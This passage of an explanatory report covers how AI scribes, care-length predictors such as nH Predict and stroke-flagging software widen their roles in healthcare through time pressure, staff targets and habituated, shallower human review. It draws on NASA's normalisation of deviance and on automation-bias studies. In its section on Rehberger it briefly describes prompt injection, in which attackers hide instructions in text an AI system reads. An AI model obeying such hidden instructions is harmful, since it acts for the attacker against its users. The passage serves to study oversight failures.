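Kingston Council in London made a different choice about the time it saved. The Local Government Association's case study *Kingston Council* reports that the council's pilot of Magic Notes grew from three social workers to more than ten, and from case reviews to staff supervision, occupational therapy assessments and care needs assessments. Writing up a supervision meeting went from 40 minutes to less than 10. The council used the time savings to justify an efficiency saving, which it put towards services that prevent people from needing care. This is a legitimate choice, and arguably a good one, but the council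 can't also use that time to review drafts. The pilot found that transcripts were less accurate when clients had few verbal skills, so some records would need more review than the average suggests.

### How extra appointments use up the saved time

The imaginary clinic shows how quickly this can happen. Before the clinic adopted the scribe, each doctor saw 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each and spent 6 minutes writing each note. Notes took two hours of a seven-hour day.

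Now suppose the scribe drafts every note at once, so that the doctor has only to check it. If the day stays the same length and the managers add no patients, she has the full 120 minutes for checking. Each extra appointment takes 15 minutes from that total and also produces another note to check. With *k* extra appointments, the minutes left per note are:

(120 − 15*k*) / (20 + *k*)

| Extra appointments (*k*) | Notes to check | Minutes left in total | Minutes per note |
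|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 90 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 23 | 75 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 26 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

If the review that the permitted role requires takes 3 minutes, including adding whatever the draft left out, the doctors can take on at most three extra appointments and still have enough time for it. They were spending about two minutes on it in January, so they may have been falling short from the start.

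A manager could wrongly conclude that the scribe frees enough time for four more appointments by leaving out the notes for the new patients. If checking a draft takes 3 minutes and writing a note took 6, the scribe saves 3 minutes on each of 20 notes, or 60 minutes in total, which is enough for four 15-minute appointments. But with four more patients, the doctor has 24 drafts to check, which takes 72 minutes, and she has 60.

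The managers are also unlikely to add all four at once. If they add one every couple of months, each addition cuts the doctor's time per note by a minute or less. The fourth cuts it by about 46 seconds and leaves too little time for a careful review. Nobody has changed the permitted role, which still requires the doctor to read the whole draft, but she no longer has time to do so for every patient.

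The 3 minutes is an assumption. If a careful review takes 2 minutes, the clinic can add four appointments, but if it takes 4 minutes, the clinic can add only two. The clinic should therefore time some careful reviews, including those of long and complicated consultations, before deciding how many appointments to add.

Cook and Rasmussen would expect the appointments to arrive. They cite a "law of stretched systems", which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity", so people use any improvement at once. They also warn that gains from information technology may disappear as the marginal boundary moves. The law is an observation about overstretched services, and Morgan's refusal to raise caseloads suggests a manager can resist it, at least for a while.

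Lack of time doesn't fully explain how quickly the clinic's doctors review notes. Even with six extra appointments, they have more than a minute per note, but by autumn they were spending a few seconds. If their schedule leaves time for a proper review and they still don't do one, habit is the more likely cause, and cancelling appointments won't fix it.

### Where to look for pressure

The extra appointments are only one of the places where a demand for efficiency can widen the scribe's role.

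| Pressure point | What it tends to widen | Where the managers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A business case that promises savings | Less review, because someone has already spent the time | The budget |
| A target for appointments or caseloads | Less review, and more weight on the draft | Rotas and team targets, including unofficial ones |
| Vacancies and backlogs | New users and new groups of patients | Staffing plans and waiting lists |
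| A supplier's new feature | New tasks | Update notices, menus and templates |
| An AI tool that staff already have for other work | Shadow use | Software licences |
| A colleague's shortcut | New tasks and less review | Conversations with staff |

Most of these leave a written trace before the role widens, so the managers can question them in advance. The last one usually doesn't, and the managers will hear about it only if staff can mention a shortcut without getting into trouble.

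### Questions to ask

**A business case.** Suppose the scribe's supplier tells the clinic that it will free two hours per doctor per day.

- *Who will get the two hours?* If the business case lists them both as time for careful review and as room for more patients, it has counted them twice.
- *Has anyone subtracted the checking?* The figure should allow for checking every draft, including the drafts for any extra patients.
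- *How did someone measure the saving?* Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* lists surveys of people's own estimates and funding by AI companies among the weaknesses of productivity research. Timing the work before and after is better. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a plan to take baseline measurements with councils for the UK government's own transcription tool.
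- *What result would count as a failure?* The managers should choose at least one measure that would get worse if doctors stopped reading the drafts.
- *Could staff simply write less?* Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* notes that social workers lose time by recording more than they need to. Cutting an unnecessary form saves time and adds nothing for anyone to check.

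**A target.** The same questions apply to appointments, caseloads and, in a hospital, length of stay.

- *What would a conscientious doctor have to skip to meet it on a bad day?* If the answer is the review, the target conflicts with the permitted role.
- *Who set it, and had they read the permitted role?* A team manager can undo a director's promise without knowing that there was one.
- *Could staff meet it if the scribe broke down for a day?* If they couldn't, the clinic has come to depend on the scribe, and its doctors will find it harder to reject a bad draft.

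New features can widen a tool's role. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, the project page for the social work study, notes that some transcription tools already offer recommendations and that others produce documents ready for an organisation's own systems.

- *Will it switch itself on?* The clinic needs to know whether it can turn the feature off, and for which users.
- *Does it add anything that nobody said?* A suggested blood test needs a different kind of checking from a summary, because the doctor can't check it against her memory of the conversation.
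- *Which step does it remove?* Some councils have considered automating the transfer of drafts into their records. Copying a draft across by hand is tedious, but it is also a moment when somebody might read it.
- *Which entry in the permitted role would have to change?* If the feature would change any of them, the request goes to Dr Hallam before anyone tries it on a patient.

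## Telling when advice has become the decision

When social workers start letting a home-care score determine a client's visits, the score is still labeled guidance and one of them still signs the form. Unlike a new feature, which shows up in a menu, this change is visible only to a manager who looks at how staff treat the score and what happens to people who disagree with it.

### Why agreeing is easier than disagreeing

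Suppose the recommendation based on a client's score is seven visits a week, but the social worker thinks he needs ten. She can accept seven with one click. To get ten, she has to fill in a form, write out her reasons and wait for a manager's approval. If each form takes 20 minutes and she disagrees about three clients a day, the forms take her an hour a day. She will probably start saving her objections for the worst cases, even though nobody has told her to follow the score.

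She also takes more of a risk by disagreeing. If she accepts seven visits and the client has a fall, she can say she followed the council's tool, but if she insists on ten and the team overspends, the form shows that it was her decision. Written reasons can be useful, but asking for them only from people who disagree makes agreement the default.

Managers may then begin to measure how often each team follows the score, because they can look this up in a database immediately, whereas finding out whether clients got the right number of visits takes months. A team that often departs from the score looks inconsistent next to the others, so managers ask it to explain and eventually set a target for how often teams should follow the score.

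This can happen without automation bias. The social worker may be certain the score is wrong and follow it anyway. Training her to be more sceptical won't help, because she is sceptical already. The council would have to change the form and the target.

### Three tests

A manager can check for this with three questions, mostly using records that the organisation already keeps.

| Question | The output is still advice if | It has become the decision if | Where to look |
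|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain? | Everyone gives a reason, or nobody does | Only people who depart from the output give one | Forms, approval rules, staff appraisals |
| How often do people depart from it? | They do so regularly, in both directions | They almost never do, or only when it saves money | Outputs set beside final decisions |
| Does anyone consult anything else? | The reasons mention facts that the system didn't have | The reasons repeat the output, or someone fixed the outcome before assessing the person | Case notes and their dates |

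A manager can often answer the first question just by reading one form. The answer to the second is easy to misread because staff should agree with a good score most of the time. One way to check is to have a few social workers assess a sample of clients before seeing the score. If they would have departed from the score for 15 clients in 100, but the council's records show departures for only 2 in 100, staff are following the score in most of the cases where they would have chosen differently.

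To answer the third question, the manager can cover up the score in a case file and check whether the rest of the file would justify the decision. If it wouldn't, the score determined the decision.

### What nH Predict was for

American hospitals often send older patients to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65, typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. By 2023, more than 31 million people had instead chosen Medicare Advantage, which private insurers provide. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated how those insurers decided when to stop paying.

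Several of the insurers used NaviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its program nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. NaviHealth said it used the tool to guide families and care staff on what help a patient would need, not to decide coverage. A spokesman told KFF Health News that the tool's predictions "are estimates only", though the outlet noted that NaviHealth boasted on its website of saving insurers money.

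The tool addressed a real problem. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients as long as Medicare would pay. Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand patients' needs, and that the problem was how the company used it.

STAT's first example is Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 the algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or reach the toilet alone. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

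A forecast like this can be accurate and still make a bad deadline. Suppose five similar patients turn out to need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days of care. The average is 17 days, so 17 is as good as a single forecast can be. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, the last two patients lose 14 days of care between them, while the first three gain nothing from the extra days. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician whom STAT consulted, made the same point when she said the neediest patients would suffer.

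### The staff targets

Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought NaviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Former employees said that after the purchase, managers began to question attempts to extend a stay past the predicted date and asked whether people who made several attempts needed retraining.

Internal documents that STAT obtained show that in 2022, NaviHealth's case managers had to keep patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's projection. The target for 2023 was under 1%. NaviHealth calculated the percentage across patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, under the 2023 target they could stay for no more than 101 between them.

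Chance makes a 1% margin very hard to keep to, even for an aggregate target, which sounds fairer than a deadline for each patient because a short stay can make up for a long one. The stays of the five imaginary patients happen to balance, adding up to exactly the 85 days the forecast allots them. One case manager whom STAT observed had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days to share among everyone. Suppose individual stays typically miss the forecast by about 6.5 days in either direction, as in the example, and one patient's delay doesn't affect another's. The total will then typically miss by about 6.5 × √27, or 34 days. Even if the forecasts were right on average, a case manager who let everyone stay as long as they needed would exceed the limit nearly half the time, so she would have to shorten some stays to meet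 it reliably.

Case managers assembled the records, ran the algorithm and recommended more care or a denial, but the final decision to stop paying belonged to a physician reviewer. In 2021, several case managers complained that reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document.

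Case managers also had instructions for answering nursing homes that objected. If a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the projection came from comparison with similar patients. A training document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" This is a clear example of the first of the three tests, because the nursing home had to explain why its patient was an exception. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

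NaviHealth also counted appeals, which were another way to depart from the forecast. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often. Another former case manager said she had to request new medical records immediately after a patient won an appeal, so that the company could restart its review and issue another denial.

Lynch said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. Two other former case managers, speaking anonymously, described similar pressure.

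UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It said that medical directors made adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it judged employees on many factors. According to NaviHealth, the 1% target was one of several measures, didn't apply to any individual patient's care, and only led supervisors to look more closely at why someone had missed it. The company did not deny that the target existed, so the dispute is over how it affected people's decisions. But the closer scrutiny was still a burden on case managers whose patients stayed longer than predicted.

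### What the Senate investigation added

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It covers prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before care begins, whereas the targets STAT reported applied to patients already in a nursing home.

UnitedHealthcare's refusals of care after hospital rose steeply, while its refusals of all kinds of care hardly changed.

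| UnitedHealthcare requests | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

NaviHealth's first full year of handling nursing-home requests for UnitedHealthcare was also 2022. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare was introducing other automation in the same years. According to meeting minutes, early tests of one model produced more denials, which the company attributed to evidence that reviewers had missed. Insurers can also deny more requests without an algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions about such requests, but the subcommittee couldn't establish how much Humana used predictive tools.

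Notes to a January 2022 presentation describe a NaviHealth employee completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. It isn't clear who wrote the notes, and UnitedHealthcare replied that if they implied that the algorithm decided admissions, they were wrong. However, one current and one former NaviHealth employee had told STAT that the company used the algorithm to screen requests for nursing-home care until the summer of 2023. If they are right, NaviHealth had begun using a tool for estimating how long patients would stay to help decide whether they were admitted.

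The subcommittee cites STAT for the staff targets and didn't find them independently. It did find that CVS's reviewers could see its predictive tools' recommendations, although CVS said it didn't direct them to look. The subcommittee warns that reviewers may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even where only a human can refuse a request, and that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to appear in computer code or official filings. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff are free to disagree therefore has to ask them.

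Medicare's regulator has since told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end care on the prediction alone, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. The subcommittee objected that later guidance, in February 2024, still didn't explain how insurers should stop a prediction from influencing that reassessment. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office reports in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* that a Democrat and a Republican on the subcommittee have demanded further records from the same three companies.

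### The lawsuit in late 2026

The main case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article strongly critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, covers the case through the summer of 2026.

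In February 2025 the judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead, ruling that federal law didn't block them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying NaviHealth. The court hasn't yet decided whether the families can represent a whole class of patients. Nor has it tried the claim that the algorithm decided people's care, which remains an allegation. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over a different tool. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members in the Cigna case have asked for a class of 3 million.

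People often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 100,000 patients had been denied, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the figure too high for denials in general, though others with strong cases may have been too ill to appeal. The reversals are good evidence that many of the appealed denials were wrong, but they don't measure how often the algorithm is wrong.

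### Whether nH Predict's role crept

The same pattern of obedience to a tool can develop in several ways, which call for different remedies. An organisation could tell them apart by comparing its earliest records with later ones.

| Explanation | Early records | Later records |
|---|---|---|
| The role crept | Decisions often differ from the output | They differ less and less, with no instruction to account for it |
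| Someone chose to widen it | Decisions often differ from the output | They differ less soon after a dated target, rule or training document |
| The developer or buyer designed it to decide | Contracts or plans depend on people following the output | Little changes |
| Staff misused it from the start | The instructions say it only advises, but staff follow it from the first weeks | Little changes |

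For nH Predict, the targets are strong evidence of a choice, because somebody at NaviHealth set them at 3% and then at less than 1%. Former staff also remember a change after the purchase. One said a tool for anticipating length of stay became one where "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

The purchase can't explain everything, because the algorithm's forecast seems to have determined when Walter's payments stopped a year before the purchase. NaviHealth's business had also depended on shorter stays from early on, since it offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and share any savings with the insurer. That is some evidence that the company intended the forecast to decide when payments stopped, though a company can also save money with a forecast that staff are free to reject.

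Most likely, the forecast already heavily influenced some cases before 2020, and managers then deliberately increased its influence. Comparing actual and predicted stays for each month since the tool's first use would test this. If the gap narrowed suddenly after each target was set, that would support this account. A close match from the first month would instead suggest design or early misuse. The documents that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce may help show whether design was responsible.

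### Software that flags suspected strokes

Advice can also become a decision when people are in a hurry, even if they have no target to meet. A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Patients do better with quick treatment, but a scan may wait in a queue before a specialist reads it. Software from companies such as Viz.ai and RapidAI looks for signs of a blockage and alerts doctors to the scans that seem most urgent.

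Imaging software for intracranial large vessel occlusion is only supposed to change the order in which doctors read scans. An imaging physician is still supposed to read every scan, including those the software doesn't flag. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter dated 11 April, reminded health care providers of this because information from real-world use suggested that some might not know it.

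The letter warns against relying on the software for any diagnostic decision. A flag marks a suspicion that a doctor still has to confirm, and a scan without a flag may still show a blockage. The software may not cover every artery in the brain, so doctors need to know which ones the manufacturer designed and tested it for.

Trusting the absence of a flag is especially dangerous. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 blockages. If doctors use it only to sort the queue, a physician still reads those ten patients' scans in their normal turn, much as would happen without the software. If doctors treat an unflagged scan as clear, the software is just as accurate, but its errors become missed diagnoses, and the same ten patients may get no treatment until someone notices the mistake.

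In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, physician Vivek Bansal suggested that if teams were relying on the software too much, it might be because they were trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time. When a stroke team waits for a second opinion, both the patient and the doctor lose time. This pressure can lead doctors to defer to the software's flag even if no manager measures how often they agree with it.

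BioWorld's report on the letter pointed out that doctors in the US are allowed to use a product outside its labelled purpose. A stroke team could decide to do so after weighing the risks. The FDA was worried about teams that might do so without realising it, and therefore without weighing the risks.

The FDA updated the letter on 26 July 2023 to add a newly published study by Kunst and colleagues on how some of these products perform in practice, but left its recommendations unchanged. The agency relaxed its approach to decision-support software in January 2026, but these products are still regulated as devices because software that analyses medical images doesn't meet the first of the four criteria for exemption.

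The letter is good evidence that the software's makers didn't design it to diagnose, if the software leaves every scan in the queue and is labelled only for setting priorities. But the letter doesn't include how many hospitals misused the software, when the misuse began, or whether any patient was harmed, so we can't tell from it whether hospitals came to misuse the software gradually or did so from the start.

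A hospital could use its own records to tell whether the software's advice has become the decision, by comparing when a physician read each scan with when the stroke team acted on it or sent the patient elsewhere. If teams were acting before the reading in the first weeks after installation, they probably misunderstood the software from the start, and better training might be enough. If they used to wait for the reading and gradually stopped, the software's role widened over time, and the hospital should check whether its physicians read scans quickly enough for a team to wait. If a written protocol tells staff to stand down when no flag appears, someone chose the wider role, and the hospital could ask them what evidence they had.

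## Testing whether human review still catches errors

By autumn, a doctor at the imaginary clinic spends a few seconds on each draft, although her timetable allows more. She never decided to stop reading, but each time a quick look did no harm, she checked the next draft slightly faster. Diane Vaughan's study of how NASA lost a space shuttle is the best-known account of a careful organisation gradually lowering its standards in this way.

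### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed. NASA had known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that records in the National Archives changed her first impression that this was a typical case of misconduct, with managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

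Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, traces the disaster to one early decision. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings at all. When some appeared, they analysed it, concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed, and judged the risk acceptable. That decision became the precedent for the next one, and a cycle began:

1. A shuttle came back with damage that the engineers hadn't expected.
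2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They studied it and often found something to fix, since even a piece of lint on a seal could cause damage.
4. They formally accepted the risk that remained.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.

Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had accepted before, instead of with the original standard, which allowed none. The limit therefore moved a little with every cycle, though nobody intended this.

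The warnings were also much less clear at the time than they seem now. After a flight with damage, several might have none, which suggested the repair had worked. In January 1985 the worst damage so far followed three nights at about 20°F (−7°C), but the engineers had no proof that cold was to blame and didn't expect such weather again. By the middle of that year the seals were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. Vaughan calls these mixed, weak and routine signals.

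NASA had a formal check that should have stopped this pattern. Before each launch, a four-tier review examined the engineers' risk assessments, and anyone could challenge them. But Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so the review confirmed each decision instead of reversing the pattern.

The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They had little numerical evidence, and some of their charts came from earlier presentations that used the same data to recommend launching. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, and she describes the failure as one of conformity. Seventeen years later NASA lost a second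 shuttle, Columbia, after growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank. "We were comfortable with it," the programme manager said of the foam a few days afterwards.

### Rehberger's application to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable, and let it trigger actions with real consequences, although the models don't consistently follow instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. A company that hasn't yet suffered a successful attack may wrongly conclude that it is secure.

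The comparison fits the clinic in one important way. A doctor who reads half of each draft in June sees only a small change from May, when she read two-thirds, although the change since January is large.

The comparison with NASA fits less well in other ways. Willison summarises normalisation of deviance as what happens when organisations get away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan expected to find something close to this at NASA, but didn't. A doctor who signs a draft unread is breaking the clinic's rule. The closer parallel to NASA would be managers who follow procedure by reviewing the scribe's reported errors every quarter, but accept the errors because they resemble last quarter's.

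NASA's engineers could also examine the boosters after a flight and see the damage. A doctor who doesn't read a draft won't see its errors, and they may stay in the record until they harm somebody. But NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger disaster, and a busy scribe produces that many notes in minutes. A hospital can therefore measure how often its reviewers miss errors, whereas NASA had too few flights to measure how often it would lose a shuttle.

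Growing trust is sometimes justified, because people learn which tools are reliable by using them. If an AI scribe has worked well for a year, some trust in it is reasonable, and how much can partly be calculated.

### What a hundred good notes prove

Suppose 1 draft in 200 contains a serious error, such as a wrong dose, and the errors fall at random. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day reads 100 drafts a week, and the chance that none of them contains a serious error is (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. In a typical week, then, about seven of the clinic's twelve doctors have none to find, however carefully they read, even though the clinic's 1,200 drafts contain about six serious errors.

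A hospital service that produces 1,000 notes a day will have about five serious errors to catch among them. The table shows how many get through at three levels of review.

| Share of serious errors that reviewers catch | Errors reaching records per day | Per year of 250 working days | Chance that one doctor notices no serious error in 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 125 | 64% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 625 | 78% |
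| 10% | 4.5 | 1,125 | 95% |

As a doctor checks an AI scribe's notes less carefully, she notices fewer errors, so the scribe seems to be getting better. If she trusts it more as a result, she will check even less carefully. Nothing in her own experience will correct her until she learns of an error she missed.

A run of drafts without errors is also weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. Even if 3 in every 100 drafts contained a serious error, a doctor would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row without one. So if she checks 100 drafts, misses nothing and finds no serious errors, she can be fairly confident only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%, which is six times the rate in this example.

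Real errors are more common in some situations than in others. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who used these tools, found that 38% of them saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex history. A doctor with mostly straightforward patients could go much longer without seeing a serious error, and could be badly unprepared for the first complicated patient.

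Reviewers can reach about the 90% in the table. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. But it also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Reviews of that length would leave room in the clinic's timetable for only one extra appointment a day.

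### The reliance bias paradox

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a possible "reliance bias paradox" in the use of an ambient scribe called TORTUS. At the workshop, on 5 February 2026, people from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators suggested that clinicians might come to rely on the scribe's proven accuracy and stop checking its notes as intended, which would weaken one of the safeguards that made it safe.

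An improvement in the software could leave patients worse off. Suppose an update cuts serious errors from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 notes, but doctors come to trust the software more and catch only 50% of the errors instead of 90%. The number of errors reaching the record would then rise from 0.5 to 1.25 per 1,000 notes. Doctors would have to catch at least 80% of the errors after the update for patients to be no worse off.

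The participants raised this as a risk but had not measured it, and the document states that it does not represent MHRA policy. The risk still matters a great deal to the MHRA's position, because in July it treated summarising scribes as administrative products on the understanding that a clinician checks their output.

### Experiments in a single session

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers observe people working with a tool only once. In one much-cited example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct about 45% of the time.

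Newer experiments have used language models, which explain their advice and often cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy unaided and 82.6% with a model's help. With a supporting citation, they accepted the model's correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

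A supporting citation therefore made participants more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain, because participants themselves rated which sources supported an answer, and wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to spot anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, counted automation bias only where the AI's advice led to an error that was unlikely to occur without it, and found it about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these errors significantly more frequent, but participants relied more heavily on the AI's output when hurried, so their wrong answers moved closer to the AI's wrong answers. Because the experiment found few cases of automation bias, it might have missed a real effect on frequency.

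In the experiment closest to a scribe's work, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and doctors might take more care when replying to real patients.

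In these experiments, people sometimes followed bad advice from a tool they had just started using. None of the experiments can show habituation, because nobody had time to get used to the tool. After six months, the same people might do worse, or they might learn the tool's weaknesses and do better.

### Studies that follow people over time

The most detailed evidence on habituation comes from cancer care. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed an AI system for planning radiation treatment through its first 12 months of routine use in a five-site North American hospital group. The system proposes a dose plan, which staff review and adjust. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions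 in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

The system did well on the hospital's own measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But the researchers also noticed what they call "vigilance drift". One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's version. "It looks good enough," she said. Her plans remained acceptable, so the change would not have shown up in any measure of quality. A senior oncologist said that his intuition was "rusting" and that he less often sensed that something was wrong with a plan.

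Staff relaxed most on routine cases, where even the sceptics thought it reasonable to trust the system, and became more watchful on rare or complicated ones. Experienced staff seemed to know when to ignore the AI, but some of the less experienced felt safe with it even in difficult cases.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal, and the paper gives no timings.

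The study is good evidence that staff noticed themselves checking less, but weaker evidence of how many errors they missed, because it gives no monthly figures for missed errors and had no comparison group. During the year, the researchers also added a display of what colleagues had changed and why, so they were no longer observing an undisturbed workplace. The paper also quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although its table lists only twelve, which casts some doubt on its record-keeping.

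A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues has firmer numbers, but on a different question. It looked at how well doctors performed without AI after their clinics began routinely using it to highlight possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it was introduced and 648 without it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

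The review treats this result as an early signal. The study did not randomize patients, so those who had an unassisted examination after the AI arrived may have differed from those who had one before. The season or some other trend could also have contributed, and the study covered only three months on either side of the AI's arrival. The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

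Some evidence on trainees points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked early training with AI to better performance in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect who those doctors were.

Skill loss and habituation are different problems. The Polish doctors were working without AI, so their results don't show how carefully they checked its suggestions. But reviewing also depends on skill. A doctor who hasn't written a note from scratch for two years may read every line of a draft and still not notice what it leaves out.

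### When experienced users approve more

Usage records can show changes in behaviour that people might not report in an interview. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Users can approve the agent's actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

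That looks like habituation, but the same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work as a whole, stepping in when it went wrong. On this reading, experience justifies less checking of individual steps because people have learned where problems usually occur.

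Each reading could be true of some users. Deciding between the readings would require knowing how many harmful actions each group let through, which the figures don't include. People who come back for 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent has worked well, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the more favorable reading.

The kinder reading also applies less well to a scribe. A programmer can test finished code and undo a bad change, but once a doctor signs a note, there may be no later check against what the patient said. A clinic could still decide to let doctors skim short, routine notes so that they have more time for long ones, much as the radiation staff did. That might well be a good policy, but the clinic would need to adopt it openly and have some evidence that the skimmed notes are safe.

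### Designing a seeded-error test

The clinic can't judge how well doctors review AI-drafted notes by counting their corrections. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the doctors said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better drafts, or they may not have been checking them. A test with seeded errors can distinguish between these explanations because the tester knows how many errors there were to find.

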